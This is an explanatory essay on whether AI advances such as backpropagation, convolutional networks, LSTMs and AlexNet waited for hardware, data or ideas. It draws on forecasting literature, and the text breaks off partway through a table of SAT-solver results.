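# Did AI advances wait for hardware, or did hardware make their discovery possible?

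## What is the difference between an algorithm that waited for hardware and one that hardware helped to find?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when people write better software, build faster computers, and collect more or better training data. These inputs also affect one another. A faster computer may make an old method usable, or it may let researchers run the experiments that lead them to a new one. The two effects look alike because in both cases an advance follows soon after better hardware, but they have different consequences for how fast AI will improve and how far ahead anyone can prepare for it.

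### Background

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers so that each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error.

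Engineers measure training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Researchers also use FLOP to try out methods, and this experimental compute is separate from the final model's training compute.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, and that proportion can be small. On one curve in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, halving the error measure from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute, which gives an exponent of about −0.05.

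A better method can do the same job with less computing. Katja Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, compares two Go programs. MoGo, among the best of its time, simulated 64 games before each move, while the weaker FatMan needed 1,024 to play equally well (though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing). In machine learning, algorithmic progress means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of a single method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an older method. Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, points out that this factor may change with the size of the model.

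Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Many alignment techniques are algorithms that act on neural networks, so we can also ask whether the computers had to come before them.

### A test with three dates

A shelved algorithm is a method published before hardware could run it at the scale where it succeeds. Its shelf time is the number of years between publication and the first affordable hardware on which it works. This delay can also damage the method's reputation. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, while good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for a time.

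Compute-enabled experimentation is the discovery of new methods through tests that earlier hardware could not run or that researchers could not previously afford. These methods did not already exist, so researchers had to try many designs, most of which failed, on computers that had only just become cheap enough.

A late idea is a method that existing hardware could have run years before anyone thought of it, so its timing depended on people rather than hardware.

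We can sort an advance into one of these patterns by looking up three dates: when the idea appeared in print, when a decisive trial became affordable, and when the method succeeded. A decisive trial is an experiment large enough to show whether the method beats its rivals. Suppose the decisive trial of a method for transcribing speech requires 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a university laboratory could first afford that much computing in 2005.

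| Publication | Trial affordable | Success | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2005 | 2006 | Shelved algorithm, shelf time 15 years |
| 2007 | 2005 | 2007 | Compute-enabled experimentation, if the authors found it by running many trials |
| 2017 | 2005 | 2017 | Late idea |
| 1990 | 2005 | 2015 | Shelved algorithm until 2005, then short of something else, such as data |

The invented history with a 2015 success matters because hardware is often not the only thing missing. A method may also need a large collection of labeled recordings, and if nobody assembles one until 2014, the delay after 2005 was due to a lack of data. A researcher who looked only at the dates of publication and success would wrongly attribute all 25 years to hardware.

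The test has two weaknesses. One is that it can miss the compute used in the search, since a design that takes little compute to try may have taken a lot to find. Suppose finding the 2017 version took full-size trials of 64 designs, and that computing per dollar doubled every two years. If one trial first fitted the laboratory's budget in 2005, the whole search first fitted it six doublings, or twelve years, later, in 2017. The idea would then be compute-enabled, even though it looked late. Telling the two apart requires a record of failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish in full.

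The other is the word "affordable", whose meaning depends on the buyer's budget. Grace estimates that hardware prices take about fifteen years to fall far enough for a million dollars' worth of computing to cost a thousand. That is as long as the entire shelf time in the invented example. If a rich company or a government could have run the trial in 1990 and chose not to, the method was delayed because no one thought the trial worth the money, not because the hardware was lacking.

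Many advances also fit more than one pattern, because a method is rarely a single idea. The core may be a shelved algorithm that needs refinements before it outperforms other methods, and researchers may find those refinements only through compute-enabled experimentation. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reprints an email that describes such a case. In October 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, when other entrants were near 25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, wrote that the method was "my good old convolutional net", an established kind of network for images, with "a few tricks". An efficient program for graphics chips let the team train a model in about a week on one machine, and they spent eight months trying ways to improve the results.

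According to LeCun, both the old network and the months of tinkering needed the graphics chips. An accurate classification would date each component separately and then measure how much it contributed. Researchers usually measure this with an ablation, an experiment in which they remove one component of a system and record how much worse the system performs.

### Where the question came from

The ImageNet email is a small part of a report Grace wrote to find out how fast algorithms improve in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley released it on August 2, 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Grace wanted to know what to expect if AI systems ever improved their own software, and looked for fields with good records of past improvement. Where possible, Grace took the total progress in a field and subtracted what faster hardware alone would have produced. The report covers six domains,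 one of which, game playing, includes chess and Go.

| Domain | Rate of improvement | Hardware's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Little; the competitions used similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing power rose ten-thousand-fold |
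| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | None; the tests used fixed, modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Elo points measure how strong a player is, and a stone is one unit of handicap in Go. The solvers that doubled in speed handle mixed integer programming, in which some of the quantities to optimize must be whole numbers.

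Grace concluded that, across the domains, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In some individual cases, algorithms contributed more than hardware. For one class of linear programs, a common type of optimization problem, algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speedup while hardware brought a 1,600-fold speedup over the same period. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of model spin systems in physics by three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms sped them up by another seven.

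Grace gives most of the reasons for treating these figures with some suspicion. Scientists who want funding for simulations have a motive to report the ones that sped up most, and the physics examples came from a document by such scientists. Competitions are safer evidence, because the organizers pick the problems before they know the results. Even in competitions, the pace was uneven. On industrial and handcrafted satisfiability problems, solution times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. The effects of hardware and software can also be hard to separate. One Swedish list of chess ratings shows all of its recent progress in a single jump at the end of 2008, when the list moved to faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could separate the two effects only because other lists, which had kept the same hardware, also showed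 a jump. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a later summary by a group that studies AI forecasting, repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence".

Subtracting the direct effect of hardware also does not show what caused the rest of the progress. If a programmer in 2005 switches to a method from 1980 because machines have become fast enough for it, the gain counts as software. The same is true if the programmer finds a new method by running ten thousand experiments that nobody could have run in 1980. An even split between hardware and algorithms is therefore compatible with hardware having caused nearly all the progress.

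The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen Grace's findings before their release, asked in 2013 why hardware and algorithms improve at such similar rates. Large companies make hardware, with enormous factories and tight coordination, while algorithms seem to come from many small groups who watch and copy one another. Hanson's preferred answer treats compute-enabled experimentation as a general law. There are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, he suggested, but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. As machines get faster, researchers can explore more of these ideas, and some turn out to beat the best existing method.

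Soon afterwards Hanson added a second route from hardware to software. People may already know better algorithms that are not worth using on small machines, because some methods have a high fixed overhead but are faster on large problems. Suppose one method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000n. At size 100, the n² method needs 10,000 steps and the 1,000n method needs 100,000. At size 10,000, the n² method needs 100 million steps and the 1,000n method needs only 10 million. The 1,000n method is a shelved algorithm if a field rightly ignores it while its computers can manage only small problems, then adopts it when the machines improve, without needing a new idea.

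Hanson considered other explanations and found them weaker. Many digital technologies do not improve fast, so being digital does not seem to explain the pace. Better software tools might speed up both chip design and programming, but such tools play little part in accounts of either field. Better algorithms might drive hardware progress, but people in the industry don't usually describe it that way. Critics of the hardware explanation have since proposed that an outside cause, such as economic growth or the speed at which researchers learn from one another, sets the pace of both hardware and algorithms. But the same cause should have pushed many other technologies along at a similar rate, and few have kept up with computers.

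Erdil's *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* explains why better algorithms and greater resources might contribute about equally to progress without either driving the other. An earlier estimate that Erdil coauthored attributes 40% of the improvement in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 to better algorithms and 60% to more compute and data. Erdil treats performance as the product of two factors, the resources a field uses and its efficiency in using them, so the growth rate of performance is the sum of their growth rates. A factor with present level F and investment I grows at the rate θF^(−β)I^λ, where θ sets the overall pace, β reflects how much harder further gains become, and λ reflects how strongly growth responds to extra spending at a given moment. Someone who wants the fastest progress will split the budget so that an extra dollar does equal good in either factor. If everything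 grows exponentially, investment in each factor then grows as fast as the whole budget, and each factor grows at λ/β times that rate, so two factors with similar values of λ/β will contribute about equally.

But Erdil grants that there is no good reason to expect the two ratios to be similar, so the model explains the original coincidence only by assuming another. The model also assumes that someone sets both budgets together. Erdil notes that it therefore fits poorly for niche problems where hardware gets cheaper because of worldwide investment aimed at other uses. Most of Grace's domains look like this. In chess, for example, programmers did not decide how much the world spent on processors.

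Hanson's explanation seems stronger for those domains, though a rough match between noisy rates is weak evidence for any theory. Even if his explanation is right, we cannot tell from the match whether hardware made old methods practical or helped researchers find new ones, because algorithms would improve at about the same rate as hardware in either case. Settling that requires experiments or the history of particular methods.

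AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda for forecasting research, lists projects for studying whether hardware and software advance "relatively independently" or whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software. The shortest, at a guess of 10 hours, was to think through plausible models of how the two interact. Interviews with AI researchers would take about 20 hours, and a search for applications whose hardware stayed largely constant and then jumped would take about 80. The two longest projects, at about 2,000 hours each, would have a modern researcher work on 1980s machines and someone with only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks work on modern ones. A related project, measuring how much hardware contributed to one narrow area of AI, was still listed as open in AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018). In January 2024 Sevilla, of the research group Epoch,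 listed two questions as unanswered: what ratio of experimentation to theory lay behind major breakthroughs, and why hardware and software had made similar contributions. For language models, Sevilla put these contributions at 6.5 orders of magnitude for hardware and 5 for software.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasters often treat software and hardware as separate inputs. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes for an update to the AI 2027 timelines forecast, collects evidence on each, including an estimate that the efficiency of language models rises 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year. If software progress depends on hardware, a slowdown in the growth of computing will slow both, and a forecast that holds the software rate constant will put the arrival of AI too early. The dependence may be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach,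 Fogelson and colleagues, estimates that innovations account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale, while the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold, and that much of the difference comes from methods whose efficiency gains increase with the size of the training run.

The same uncertainty affects arguments about limiting compute. A cap would keep algorithms that are waiting for hardware out of use, and if it also covered compute for experiments, it would slow the search for new methods. It would do little to prevent late ideas, which could have run on earlier hardware. Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains on their own. The research organization Forethought worries about the opposite possibility. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which it published, considers a feedback loop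 in which AI systems improve AI software without new hardware. If such a loop is possible, a shortage of chips will not hold it back.

The size of the experiments also matters. In the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, people disagree about whether a pause on large training runs would slow algorithms down. Some doubt it, because computing would keep getting cheaper and the day-to-day experiments behind better algorithms do not need record-breaking runs. Others suspect that large experiments play some part. Limiting algorithm research while computers pile up carries a different risk, a hardware overhang, which is a stock of existing machines that a new algorithm could exploit at once. The researcher Tom Davidson raised this objection to a 2026 policy scenario. *Plan A* reports his worry about "dry tinder", computing power that rules keep away from capabilities research but that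 developers could quickly redirect if the rules broke down.

For alignment, the patterns differ in lead time, the years between when a technique can usefully be developed and when it is needed. If alignment techniques tend to be shelved algorithms, people can work them out on paper now, before the systems that need them exist. If they come mostly from experiments on capable models, early work will stall until those models exist, and the time left to develop them may be short. If a technique is a late idea, today's computers can already test it, and it is delayed only because nobody has thought of it yet.

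## How long did the ideas behind deep learning wait for computers?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. It took over much of AI research after 2012, but its main components were decades old by then. The table gives dates for four of them. The dates when each became affordable to test are the least certain, because few researchers recorded what their experiments would have cost ten years earlier.

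| Method | Published | Decisive trial affordable | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, an artificial neuron that learns | 1957–58 | At once | By 1962, on simple patterns |
| Backpropagation, a way to train many layers | 1970; for neural networks, 1974–82 | Probably before 1970, for small problems | 1986 |
| Convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters | 1979; with backpropagation, 1989 | About 1990 for digits, about 2010 for photographs | 1990s for digits, 2012 for photographs |
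| Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with a lasting memory | 1997 | Unclear | 2009 for handwriting, 2013 for speech |

The delay between inventing a method and getting it to work well depends on the task as well as the method. Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits almost as soon as researchers trained them with backpropagation, but they took another two decades to work well on large collections of photographs.

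### Perceptrons and backpropagation

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. When the answer is wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt proved that the rule finds suitable weights whenever a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate the two kinds of example. He did not have to wait for hardware. Liu recounts in *backstory of backpropagation* that Rosenblatt ran experiments on IBM computers and on the Mark I Perceptron, a room-sized machine that took its input from a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors.

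The perceptron's limits came from its design, so a faster computer would not have helped. It cannot learn XOR, for example, which requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) explains this with a square whose corners are the four possible inputs. The two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the "no" corners. Arithmetic also shows why XOR is impossible. With both inputs off, the sum is zero and the output must be 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so the two weights together exceed it as well, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

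Adding another layer of neurons solves XOR, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train both layers. Rosenblatt usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second. Bernard Widrow, who spent years on a similar machine with Marcian Hoff, later said they would have given their "eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

Backpropagation trains all the layers together. The computer runs an example forward through the network and measures the error in the output. It calculates how the error would change if each value in the last layer changed slightly. It then uses those results and the chain rule of calculus to calculate the same thing for the layer before, and continues back to the input. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

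Backpropagation works out how to adjust all of a network's weights in one backward pass, which takes about as much computing as the forward pass. The crude alternative is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network after each change. NETtalk, a 1986 program that learned to pronounce written English, had 18,629 weights, so this method would have needed 18,629 extra runs for every adjustment. The advantage of backpropagation grows with the size of the network.

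Hardware probably did little to delay backpropagation. Liu argues that control engineers in the 1950s already used mathematics that needed only a slight generalization to become backpropagation. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, however, said in a 1991 interview that the method typically takes 100,000 repetitions and that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive". But a network for XOR needs only nine adjustable values. If each repetition takes 100 operations, training takes ten million operations. ENIAC, an American computer from 1946, performed about 500 operations a second, so it would need less than six hours. At the same speed, a network as large as NETtalk would take about nine months, assuming six operations per weight, and computers in 1970 were far faster than ENIAC.

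People's beliefs seem to have mattered more than computers. Many researchers modeled neurons as switches that are either on or off. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't flip a switch. When Paul Werbos took a version with smooth neurons to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a "1-0 spike generator". Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard first doubted that the method would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by using it to forecast political change. Seppo Linnainmaa had described the general method in 1970, but in a Finnish master's thesis that did not mention neural networks.

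David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, but Geoffrey Hinton, his future coauthor, argued that it would get stuck on poor solutions. Hinton eventually programmed it over a weekend, and their 1986 paper with Ronald Williams made it popular. Backpropagation therefore did not exist until about 1970, and it went largely unused for roughly fifteen years after that, mainly because researchers neglected it.

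Cheaper computing might still have shortened the neglect of these ideas. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, told Serious Science that computers of the 1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. Early researchers objected on theoretical grounds that networks would get stuck on bad solutions. Experience later showed that large networks rarely do, and Liu suggests that the early researchers would have discovered this if they had had cheap computing and data.

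### Convolutional networks and the LSTM

A convolutional network checks for the same pattern everywhere in an image by sliding a filter, a small grid of weights, across the pixels and recording how strongly each patch matches. Later layers apply filters to the results, so they can combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Other layers shrink these results between steps, which makes the network less sensitive to small shifts.

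Reusing each filter greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colors, or 34,848 weights. If every neuron in that layer had a separate weight for every input value, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

Kunihiko Fukushima published this design in 1979. According to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field, Fukushima set the weights by hand or with local rules, without backpropagation. Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the design with backpropagation in 1989. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using LeCun's networks by the mid-1990s, and at one point the system read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States. Attempts to use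 the networks on larger and more complex images went badly. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

The LSTM processes sequences such as speech. Earlier recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and fed their own results back in, but they quickly lost information from earlier steps. During training, the error signal passes back through the steps, and each one multiplies it by the slope of the neuron's response. For the usual S-shaped response, that slope is at most a quarter, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. If the connecting weights are about 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps. Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem in 1991. He and Schmidhuber solved it with a memory cell that passes its value to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so the signal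 neither shrinks nor grows. Small trainable gates control what enters and leaves the cell.

Their 1997 version had no forget gate, which lets the network erase old memories. Schmidhuber and two other colleagues added one in 2000, according to the tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). In *LSTM* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. Their 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time. None was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate was one of that design's two most critical components.

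Another missing part, which arrived in 2006, was a training method that let the network learn from a whole line of handwriting without anyone marking where each letter began. Stacks of LSTMs trained this way won three handwriting contests in 2009. Hardware therefore can't account for all of the twelve years between 1997 and those wins. By 2003, the LSTM had already roughly matched the standard speech systems on spoken digits.

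### AlexNet

AlexNet is the best-known example of old ideas succeeding on new machines. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted with new commentary in 2017) describes how Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran about 90 passes through the images, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics chips (GPUs) with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

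The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. By that measure, a single network had an error rate of 18.2%. The winning entry reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger set of 15 million images.

| Part of AlexNet | Age in 2012 | Effect the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers trained by backpropagation | 23 years | Removing a middle layer added about 2 points of error |
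| Rectified linear units | 2 years in its recent form | A small test network trained six times faster |
| Dropout | Months | Prevented heavy overfitting, but doubled the training steps |
| Network spread over two GPUs | New | 1.7 points less error than a half-width network on one |
| Local response normalization | New | 1.4 points less error |
| Overlapping pooling | Recent | 0.4 points less error |

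The points in the table are percentage points of error on the network's single best guess. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope doesn't shrink as the input grows. Fukushima had described the same function in 1969. Dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half at every training step. This discourages overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. The normalization step scales down a neuron's output when its neighbors respond strongly, and overlapping pooling shrinks the image between layers.

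Even if their effects simply added together, the changes in the bottom three rows would explain only 3.5 points of AlexNet's 8.2-point lead over the best published result on the 2010 version of the contest. The gain from two GPUs came mostly from having a bigger network. Dive into Deep Learning notes that later designers dropped both the split between chips and the normalization step. AlexNet fits the pattern of a shelved algorithm fairly well if we treat dropout and rectified units as recent additions to a much older core.

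Graphics chips (GPUs) had been getting closer to the speed these networks needed for several years. In 2006 researchers made a convolutional network up to four times faster by running it on a GPU. By 2010 another team had used one to train an ordinary deep network up to 50 times faster than on a standard processor. In 2011 a group of convolutional networks on GPUs won a contest for recognizing traffic signs, with half the error rate of human test subjects. The contest images measured 48 × 48 pixels, while Krizhevsky and colleagues started from images of 256 × 256, which have 28 times as many pixels.

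If AlexNet's chips also gave a fifty-fold speedup, training it once on a standard processor would have taken about nine months. Understanding AI puts the speedup in the hundreds, and a 200-fold speedup would mean three years on a standard processor. The team also needed many runs. The eight months of tinkering that LeCun described would have allowed time for about 44 full-size runs on one machine with GPUs, or many more smaller ones. On a standard processor, eight months would not have been enough for a single full-size run, which supports LeCun's view that the tinkering needed GPUs too.

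The refinements also made it practical to train larger networks on the same hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using traditional neurons, because training would have been too slow. They said their results could improve further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### What the computing would have cost

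The ideas behind deep learning may have been waiting for computers since long before LeCun's networks. Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson make that case in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026). In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, and proposed a way to measure how good such predictions are. Modern language models train on a version of the same task. Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron within a decade, and by 1962 he was discussing deep networks. Brown and Fogelson conclude that algorithms were probably not what held AI back.

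They estimate how much a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size they assume for a current frontier model, would cost on hardware from three periods.

| Hardware | Main assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP a second for nine years | About $9 billion trillion |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012 | A quarter of peak speed for seven years | About $12 billion |
| Rented Nvidia H100 chips, 2026 | 40% of peak speed at $1.50 an hour | About $105 million |

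The ENIAC figure is about 70 million times the world economy. By the same assumptions, the run would have needed about 700 trillion ENIACs working for nine years. In 2012 it would have needed about 67 Titan supercomputers working for seven years, which a government could have paid for but Hinton's group could not.

Brown and Fogelson write that the cost of computing fell 719 trillion-fold between ENIAC and Titan, but their own figures imply a fall of between 700 and 750 billion-fold, so "trillion" should presumably be "billion". They also make too much of the contrast with the 114-fold drop since 2012, because the first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14. The same computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year in the first period and 1.4 times cheaper each year in the second, so the pace hardly changed.

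These costs show that nobody could have trained a modern model in 1946, whatever ideas they had, but not that the ideas were ready. The calculation leaves out algorithms, and even with 700 trillion ENIACs, Shannon would still have needed backpropagation. Brown and Fogelson accept that some key algorithms were missing, but suggest that more computing would have brought them sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money. That is compute-enabled experimentation, so their argument for hardware relies on both patterns. They quote Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the speed of ordinary computers kept neural networks small. Small networks perform poorly, and researchers may then abandon a method before anyone finds out how to improve it.

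### Why researchers ignored methods that would later win

A method that needs more computing power than anyone has will perform worse than one that doesn't, and researchers need results to advance their careers. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that this has led AI researchers to make the same mistake for 70 years. They work as if computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. Then computing gets much cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it outperforms those programs.

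Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers began with hand-designed features such as edges, which learned networks eventually replaced. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing.

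The essay explains why good methods can go unused, but it would have been a vague guide to choosing one, because "learning" covers backpropagation and also dozens of rivals that failed. The methods that succeeded also still contained some human knowledge. Convolution, for example, assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues wanted that assumption because even 1.2 million photographs were too few for a network to learn everything from them.

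Hooker adds that the kind of computer matters as well as its price. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and these multiplications can run side by side. Ordinary processors fetch data through one narrow channel and work mostly in sequence. GPUs do many simple operations at once because video games require it. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, while a 2013 paper reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

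Engineers had tried to build parallel machines for AI much earlier. Most of the machines of the 1980s suited logic programs better than neural networks, and later neural chips were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market. The video game market eventually paid for the development of suitable hardware. Hooker considers this a fluke, which means that deep learning's delay depended partly on how long an unrelated product took to become popular. Software may have added to the delay, since the AI languages of the 1980s, LISP and Prolog, were clumsy for building neural networks.

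Old hardware could train deep networks, but not ones that were also large. Hooker therefore goes too far in writing that ordinary processors made it impossible to train deep networks with multiple layers. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers, and in 1971 the Ukrainian scientist Alexey Ivakhnenko described one with eight, which he trained one layer at a time by a different method. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

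### Did the methods wait for data instead?

AlexNet depended on its training photographs as much as on its chips. Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet by collecting pictures from the web and having people check them. They first planned to hire students, but calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service, cut that to two years. By 2009 they had 14 million images, each checked by three people, at a time when typical collections held tens of thousands.

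Hinton's team wrote at the start of the 2017 reprint that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", but at the end they called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, turns that idea into a general theory in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

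| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross infers that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that good algorithms often lie unused in the literature until someone assembles the right data.

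The inference is weak. Wissner-Gross picked the six cases himself and left out datasets that led to no breakthrough. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the breakthrough, so the gap was bound to be short. In the Atari case, the games were both the training material and the test, so the breakthrough could not have come before the dataset. The table also has no column for hardware. Deep Blue ran on special chips, and the other systems presumably used fairly recent machines, so the hardware might turn out to be as recent as the data. An ingredient that teams renew for each project will be recent at the time of a breakthrough even if it wasn't what they had been waiting for.

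The first ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, help separate the effect of data from that of computing. Every entrant had access to the new data, but the winners used an older method, support vector machines, and barely improved on existing work, according to Understanding AI. A large dataset was therefore not enough without a method that could exploit it.

The other comparison keeps the original images the same. The record error rate on MNIST, a long-used collection of handwritten digits, stalled at around 0.4% from 2003. In 2010 a plain deep network, with no convolution and no new learning method, reached 0.35% using a fast GPU program. By 2012 convolutional networks on GPUs had reached about 0.2%. Schmidhuber takes the 2010 result as a sign that exploiting modern hardware mattered more than new algorithms. The researchers did enlarge the training set by distorting the images, but that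 technique was about twenty years old and mostly required the computing power to train on so many examples. Computing power could substitute for new data here, but it could not have replaced ImageNet so easily, because distorting images of digits does not produce photographs of other objects.

Brown and Fogelson regard data as largely a product of hardware, because internet-scale text requires the internet and hundreds of millions of cheap computers. This is plausible for text but only partly true for ImageNet. Li's team still had to decide that millions of labeled pictures were worth two years of work, and a mentor told Li at the time that she had taken the idea "way too far".

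### The ideas that never worked

All of these histories trace a successful method backward, but in 1995 those methods were mixed in with all the others. Suppose researchers had published 200 ways to train a neural network by then, and four later became standard. The histories of those four would look the same as they do now, but someone choosing a method at random in 1995 would have had a one-in-fifty chance of picking one of them.

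Experts found it hard to choose between competing methods. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching neurons with an elegant learning rule, which he had invented with Terrence Sejnowski. He spent more than a year trying to make it work well. Sejnowski found that backpropagation was about ten times faster, but according to Liu, Hinton still described the Boltzmann machine as the nicest piece of theory he would ever do. Before the LSTM, researchers proposed many ways to help networks remember. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found in 1996 that random guessing solved some of the problems used to test these methods faster than the methods did. In random guessing, a computer tries sets of weights until one works.

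Judgments about which ideas mattered can also change. In 2006 Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks by first training each layer on unlabeled data. By 2012 most contest winners had dropped this step, and it seemed unnecessary, but language models later returned to training on unlabeled data in a different form.

Knowing which methods succeeded also makes it easy to find early versions of them. In Rosenblatt's 1962 book, Liu finds early forms of recurrent networks, networks that combine images with sound, and the shortcut connections that became standard after 2015. In June 2026 Schmidhuber published a retrospective on his group's work in Munich, claiming in the preface that "virtually every core building block" of modern AI systems appeared within a few months of 1991. Andreas Maier's *Five Months in Munich* replies that the people who turned those sketches into working systems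 deserve credit too. A sketch counts as a shelved algorithm only if it contains enough detail for someone with a better computer to make it work. If finding the missing details takes another decade of experiments, the sketch is little evidence of how long the finished method waited.

Hindsight weakens the claim that researchers had the answer and were only waiting for machines to run it, because they also needed the machines to find out which of their answers was right. The evidence that AlexNet needed GPUs is unaffected. Some rejected methods may still lack suitable hardware. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a newer design for vision that is awkward to train on chips built for standard networks. They may be a good idea on the wrong hardware or a worse idea, and the way to find out is to run neglected methods on machines that suit them.

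## What happens when old algorithms get new computers, and new algorithms get old ones?

Publication dates often don't show whether a method needed a faster computer. Researchers can sometimes check by running the method on a computer from another period. If an old method matches modern results on a new machine, it lacked only hardware and was a shelved algorithm. If a new method running on an old machine beats the best results of that machine's time, the hardware was already good enough, and the method looks like a late idea.

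The cleanest test is to run both old and new algorithms on both old and new computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* with programs for Boolean satisfiability, the logic problem from Grace's report. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Program | Solved on a 1999 computer | Solved on a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
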